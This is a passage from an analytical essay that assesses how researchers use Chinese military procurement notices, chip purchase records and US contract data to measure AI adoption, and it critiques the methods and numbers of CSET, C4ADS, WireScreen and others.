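Chinese experts' writing provides a way to check the findings without relying on procurement records. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on military AI and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of these and people in the defense industry wrote 16. The experts worried about how the PLA collects and manages data, its high-end sensors, and whether its communications would survive an intense conflict. They also thought its testing and technical standards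 were too weak, and many had misgivings about using AI that commanders couldn't trust. Many believed the PLA was behind the US military.

One would expect these problems to hold up AI in command, which needs data from many units and links that work under attack. The study therefore makes it more plausible, though far from proven, that the PLA had bought little because the technology wasn't ready. Bresnick warns that the authors may not know about the PLA's latest systems or be free to discuss them, and that censorship may have removed some articles. He also treated recommendations for future work as evidence of present weakness, reasoning that open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That is sensible but could overstate the doubts, since people also recommend improvements to things that already work. A military that knows its command software is poor might also respond by buying more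 of it.

### Losing access

Bresnick took his articles from a March 30, 2023 snapshot of China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a large academic database. In April, CNKI cut Georgetown University off from part of its material, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023). CSET confirmed that it had received notice of changes to its access in March.

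In May 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that American think tanks had contributed to Beijing's decision to restrict foreign access to data. According to Bloomberg's summary of the story, people with knowledge of the matter said Beijing acted at least partly because US research based on public Chinese sources had alarmed senior officials. The Journal named CSET among the institutions.

Another explanation is new regulation. China's internet regulator began requiring reviews of major data exports in September 2022. Late that year Wind, the country's largest financial data provider, told some customers that it was limiting foreign access because of the regulator's rules, according to *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (Zhu and Xie, 2023). Both explanations could be right, since alarmed officials could have pressed companies to apply the rules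 more strictly. But CNKI's foreign users also lost the national census and statistical yearbooks, which suggests a broader motive than hiding military purchases. The accounts of the Journal's story also concern data services in general. In a 2023 opinion article for TIME, CSET staff included contracts among the data that China had cut off, but they didn't say that *Harnessed Lightning* was the reason. Think-tank research plausibly contributed to the restrictions, but the evidence doesn't establish that CSET's report closed its own source.

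Access to Chinese military sources has since worsened. Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, describes rules from February 2025 that ban people from publishing undisclosed information about the military and the defense industry online. He also reports that the military has withdrawn its Air Force and Navy newspapers from public access and appears to have withdrawn *China Military Science*, one of its most authoritative journals. Supplier research has also become harder. The China Project reported that by mid-2023 the company registry Qichacha required a Chinese phone number and its competitor Tianyancha opened only from mainland China. A foreign researcher would therefore now struggle to repeat CSET's ownership checks on 273 suppliers.

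Procurement notices haven't disappeared, though. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) uses Chinese contracts dated up to January 15, 2026. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analyzed more than 3,800 military and government purchasing records. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* cites PLA requests from as late as August 2025 and mentions others from 2026. But trends are now hard to interpret, because fewer notices could mean that the PLA is buying less or publishing less. MERICS, a German research institute on China, warns that many of the sources still open will be open because they serve the authorities' interests.

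### What outsiders can check

CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* contains the text of all 343 AI notices, except for passages that would reveal where they came from, so anyone who reads Chinese can check how CSET sorted them. It omits the 180 matches CSET rejected and the thousands of public awards that matched no keyword, so outsiders can't recalculate the 1.9 percent share or the spending estimate that depends on it. The requests behind CSET's 2026 report are even harder to check. Probasco and colleagues quote them without citations because the documents are sensitive and no longer online, but invite readers to write to the team with questions.

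There is a decent case for this secrecy. If CSET named its source, the Chinese government could close it. Naming it could also endanger anyone in China who helps to collect military notices, who runs a much greater risk than an analyst in Washington. China revised its anti-espionage law in 2023 to cover all documents and data related to national security, without defining that term, and the political scientist Victor Shih told The China Project that even using publicly available information could now be a violation. That March, the authorities had detained five Chinese employees of Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, in Beijing.

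Mark Witzke, an analyst at the research firm Rhodium Group, argued the opposite in the same article, saying that someone will eventually use open data, so researchers shouldn't hold back. His argument is stronger for publishing findings than for naming sources, since a finding can be useful even if its source is hidden. But when the source is hidden, readers have to trust the researchers' translations and choice of examples. This matters more when the findings support a policy. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick used PLA notices to argue for tighter limits on chip sales, just before a congressional committee discussed bills on the subject.

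Researchers could let others check more of their work and still protect their sources. Messingschlager (2026) proposes that China scholars publish statements explaining what access they had and where it ended. CSET could go further by releasing monthly counts of notices by type and classification, which wouldn't identify a website. It could also let a second team, bound by a confidentiality agreement, measure the keyword search's recall on the unselected 2020 awards.

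## How later researchers have used purchasing records

CSET's next large study of Chinese military purchases used a language model to help choose the notices. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They found candidates with a list of keywords, then classified each one as AI or not in two ways. They checked its title against a longer keyword list, and they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini classify the notice using a fixed prompt. The team accepted the result when the two methods agreed, and a person decided the rest.

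This requires much less reading than the 2021 method, in which people reviewed every keyword match. But nobody reviews a notice that the keywords and the model both get wrong, which will sometimes happen because an inflated title can cause the same error in both. The model also can't find a contract that matched nothing on the first list. McFaul and colleagues checked a subset by hand and call the model's results accurate, but they give no error rate in their account of the method.

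Their definition is also broad. It covers any non-medical award that "may involve" AI, hardware that may enable it, and the collection, processing or labeling of data, so an ordinary database project could be counted. The first keyword list includes "Internet of Things" and "data glove".

### Who supplies the PLA?

McFaul and colleagues looked up the ownership of suppliers that had won at least two contracts. After crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parents, they had 338 suppliers, which they sorted into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning firms that report no tie to either. Nontraditional vendors made up 243 of the 338.

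| Measure | SOEs | Research institutions | Nontraditional vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | about 410 | 423 | 764 |
| Total of known prices | $242.9 million | $43.4 million | $100.8 million |
| Average known price | $747,340 | $161,438 | $170,048 |
| Most contracts won by one supplier | 90 | 92 | 20 |

(The SOE contract count is an estimate from the group's average price and its share of contracts without one.)

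Nontraditional vendors won the most contracts by a wide margin, but state-owned enterprises lead by an even wider margin in total contract value. The largest individual suppliers are also long-established organizations. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 contracts and the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group won 90, while the top nontraditional vendor, the speech-technology company iFlytek Digital, won 20. The PLA therefore buys AI from many private firms but gives its larger contracts to organizations it has long relied on.

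The ranking by contract value also depends on how one classifies the research institutes that SOEs own. These institutes won 121 contracts worth $132.9 million, more than half of the SOE total. McFaul and colleagues count them as SOEs, which makes sense if the question is who controls the supplier. Someone studying who does the technical work might instead count them as research institutions, which would then rank first with about $176 million, against $110 million for the remaining SOEs.

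All these figures leave out most of the roughly 1,200 suppliers that won a single contract. Such suppliers account for about two-fifths of the notices and $148 million of the $535.5 million in known prices. Many are probably small private firms. If so, the count of 764 understates how many contracts such firms won. The SOEs' lead in contract value is less likely to change, because nontraditional vendors would have needed about 96 percent of that $148 million to overtake them.

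The 243 firms do not prove that military-civil fusion is working, and McFaul and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the policy is responsible. The label "nontraditional vendor" adds to the difficulty, because it can apply to a company that has sold to the military for decades. iFlytek Digital was also not new to the security state. Until 2021 it was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a company with a large role in Chinese state surveillance, and it then passed to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. The data start in 2023, long after the policy began, so they cannot be compared with an earlier period.

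McFaul and colleagues offer bidding results as further evidence of competition. Nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they bid on, about the same as research institutions (61 percent) and SOEs (63 percent). The researchers point out that each notice lists at most three bidders, so many losing bids are missing. The comparison also includes only suppliers that had won at least twice, so it leaves out a private firm that bid ten times and never won. These percentages could look the same even if private firms found it much harder than SOEs to win anything at all.

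### Whether purchases are growing

McFaul and colleagues found 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 from the same months of 2024. They chose these months because some data for early 2023 are missing. The increase is 20 percent, although they give it as 16. Dividing by the later total instead of the earlier one gives just under 17, which may be how the error arose. The known value of the contracts rose by 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million.

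They conclude that the PLA "significantly expanded" its AI buying. That is plausible, but they don't report how many notices the PLA published in total in each period. If it published more notices overall in 2024, the number of AI notices would have risen too. Some of the increase could also be relabeling, since buyers had more reason to mention AI in a notice's title once chatbots had made it fashionable.

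A comparison with 2020 would be much less reliable. *Harnessed Lightning* counted 343 contracts in eight months of 2020, and the newer study counted 1,039 in eight months of 2023, but these totals can't be used to calculate a growth rate. *Harnessed Lightning* used 14 search terms, while the newer study used hundreds and included data processing and virtual reality. State-owned companies were also major buyers in the 2020 sample, whereas the PLA itself issued most of the later notices. CSET could calculate a growth rate by applying the newer method to its 2020 notices.

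### What the PLA asks for

CSET's next study examined requests for proposals (RFPs) instead of contract awards. Probasco and colleagues used the same selection method to find more than 9,000 AI-related RFPs from 2023 and 2024. They translated the RFPs with a language model and read a large subset, checking the translations against the original Chinese.

Many of the requests are for decision-support software, which helps commanders understand a situation and choose what to do. Some units wanted systems that use news, social media and business data to forecast political tension or unrest. Others wanted tools for battle, such as a "collaborative tactical cloud" to connect reconnaissance with supporting fire. Probasco and colleagues think decision-support software may appeal to the PLA partly because it doubts the judgment of its own officers. They also saw a persistent interest in sensing systems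 that detect ships and submarines, which they interpret as an effort to offset American naval strength.

They give no number for any of these uses. Some RFPs were too vague to classify and others involved several tasks, so they judged that counts could mislead, and instead mention areas where they "noted a concentration of effort". This is understandable given how much trouble CSET had sorting 343 contracts into single categories in 2021, but readers can't tell whether a "concentration" means 40 requests or 900. Allowing several labels per RFP, and publishing the counts for a random sample, would have avoided much of the difficulty.

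It's also unclear how many of the 9,000 requests involve AI. In their section on cyber operations, Probasco and colleagues write that requests for running and maintaining secure networks seldom mentioned AI techniques, and that they "erred on the side of inclusion" where a unit wanted to collect large amounts of data.

CSET's "RFPs" include early statements of intent and requests for quotations as well as open tenders, so one purchase could appear more than once, and some of the resulting awards may be classified. The totals of 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards therefore do not mean that about a third of the requests succeeded.

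Probasco and colleagues write that measuring adoption was beyond their scope, because a request for proposals doesn't show whether anyone built a workable product or whether the PLA adopted it. They hope the requests will help other researchers decide where to look for adoption.

### Following the chips

Studies of AI chips avoid the problem of deciding what counts as AI, since a model number leaves little doubt about what the buyer wanted. The first was CSET's *Silicon Twist* in 2022, which used 24 public contracts that PLA units and state-owned defense companies awarded in 2020. It identified 97 individual chips, nearly all designed by the American companies Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel or Microsemi, and found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips.

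That is good evidence that some military buyers preferred American designs, but 97 chips are too few to show how much the PLA depended on those designs. CSET also noted that the PLA often buys finished AI systems from universities and companies that use American chips. A contract for such a system might not name any chips.

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's A100 and similar chips to China, and researchers began to look for signs that the PLA was getting them anyway. McFaul and Bresnick (April 2026) report hundreds of requests for proposals for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s to model how objects appear to electromagnetic and infrared sensors. A July 2024 request was for supercomputer time from a supplier that could provide Nvidia V100s or A100s.

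McFaul and Bresnick present these cases under the heading "The PLA is acquiring advanced U.S. chips", but every case they describe there is a request. Their evidence that the PLA is "procuring" DeepSeek's models has the same gap. The gap matters less for the models because anyone can download DeepSeek's open versions, while someone has to get restricted chips across a border. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that their documents can't show the scale of the PLA's use of American chips.

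The headline of WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), which announced Costello's study of Chinese purchasing records, also presents requests to buy chips as acquisitions. Over 540 of the records name a chip model, and 177 of those name the A100, more than any other model. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes the same 540 as cases in which PLA units and academies "sought out" particular models. That wording is safer, because WireScreen itself lists failed tenders among the effects of export controls. The records also begin in 2019, so some of the 177 may be for A100s that were legal to sell at the time.

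Costello's detailed cases are stronger evidence than the totals. The National University of Defense Technology, which has been under American export restrictions since 2015, awarded Digital China, a publicly listed distributor, a contract worth about $55 million for a 474-node computing cluster. In another case, the PLA's logistics force bought $2.8 million of computing time from a commercial provider. In such purchases the chips stay in the provider's data center, so there is no delivery to the military to trace or stop.

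Some of the best evidence that buyers received the chips they sought comes from universities. In March 2026, Baptista reported for Reuters on notices showing that four Chinese universities had bought Super Micro servers with restricted chips over the previous year. Beihang University stated that it had procured a workstation with four A100s, and the Harbin Institute of Technology had procured a system with eight. Both are linked to the PLA. Baptista listed two other universities separately because it wasn't clear that their tenders had led to a purchase. He couldn't establish how the servers had reached China.

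C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) also separates awarded contracts from tenders in its table of examples. A state telecommunications institute had awarded a contract for four A100s, while Shanghai Maritime University had only put out a tender for two A800s, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China. The researchers counted at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in about six months of university and institute contracts. They treat universities as a channel to the military, but their evidence is mostly ties between institutions. For instance, Shanghai Maritime University has been a supplier to a ship-design institute owned by a state defense group. That doesn't show who would use the university's chips, which it wanted for operating a container terminal by remote control.

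Shipping records come closer than contracts to proving delivery. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. To trace a chip to a military user, a researcher would have to match these shipments with the contracts that show who wanted the chips, for example by serial number.

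Investigators sometimes have to infer which product was sold. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners had won bids from blacklisted institutions with military ties, but noted that the records didn't show Nvidia products in every deal.

Nvidia objects that the numbers of chips are tiny. In Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*, a spokesperson says that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the notices show the PLA training its own frontier model, but a weaker one to McFaul and Bresnick, because the laboratory that wanted 16 H100s planned to use existing models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which need only a handful of chips to run.

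### The same method outside the Chinese military

The United States publishes far more about its contracts than China does, but counts of US AI spending have their own problems. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, written for the Brookings Institution, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) studied how the federal AI market was changing by counting contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description.

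| Contracts effective | Number | Money committed | Potential value |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion |

Potential value is the most the government could end up paying, and in the latest batch it is nearly 13 times what the government had committed. The Defense Department accounts for almost 99 percent of it. Dawson, Denford and Desouza note in *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, a companion article for IBM, that most of the potential value is in cost-based contracts and contracts priced order by order. The department may never place many of those orders, so the $91.8 billion in potential value is a ceiling and a poor measure of spending.

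An agreement's announced value can far exceed the money committed at signing. In June 2025 the Pentagon announced an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million and committed about $2 million at signing. The agreement was an "other transaction", a flexible type of agreement outside the usual federal purchasing rules, so a count of ordinary contracts could miss it.

Denford and colleagues report that committed money grew by 966 percent, or nearly elevenfold, between the last two batches. But the last batch covers about 30 months and the one before it about 20, so committed money per month grew roughly sevenfold. Some of the other figures seem inconsistent. The article lists 657 Defense Department contracts in the 2024 batch, which has only 489 in total, so the 657 may be cumulative. It also attributes 98 percent of spending to two industry categories, but the committed funds it lists for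 them come to $383 million out of $7.2 billion.

The keyword search is the main weakness. It misses machine learning contracts that never use the term AI, and it counts the full value of a huge technology contract that mentions AI once. Because so much of the money is in a few large contracts, a handful that mention AI only once could change the total a lot.

The World Bank used a language model on a far larger scale to compare public purchases of AI in richer and poorer countries. For *AI Procurement Contracts*, a dataset behind its *World Development Report 2026*, staff had GPT-5 classify 6,127,564 contracts from the Bank, the European Union's tender database and the Open Contracting Partnership, which promotes open purchasing data. They kept 17,865 of these, about 0.3 percent, as AI-related.

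When the target is this rare, even a very good classifier can produce many false positives. If GPT-5 wrongly accepted one in a thousand ordinary contracts, that would add about 6,100 false entries, a third of the final dataset. The dataset's page gives no error rate, but the data are public, so anyone could check a few hundred of the 17,865 entries by hand to see whether this is a real problem.

Economists have also linked purchases to later events. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, examines whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government control unrest. It combines public-security agencies' contracts for the technology with records of local protests drawn from news reports. Places that had experienced unrest later bought more facial recognition. To test whether the purchases worked, the paper uses the weather, which affects whether people protest. Weather that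 normally favored protests had less effect in places that had bought more of the technology.

That is better evidence of use than anything in the military studies, because unused cameras wouldn't reduce protests. The main weakness is that the protest data come from news reports. A local government that buys facial recognition may also get better at keeping protests out of the news, which would look much like a drop in protests in the data.
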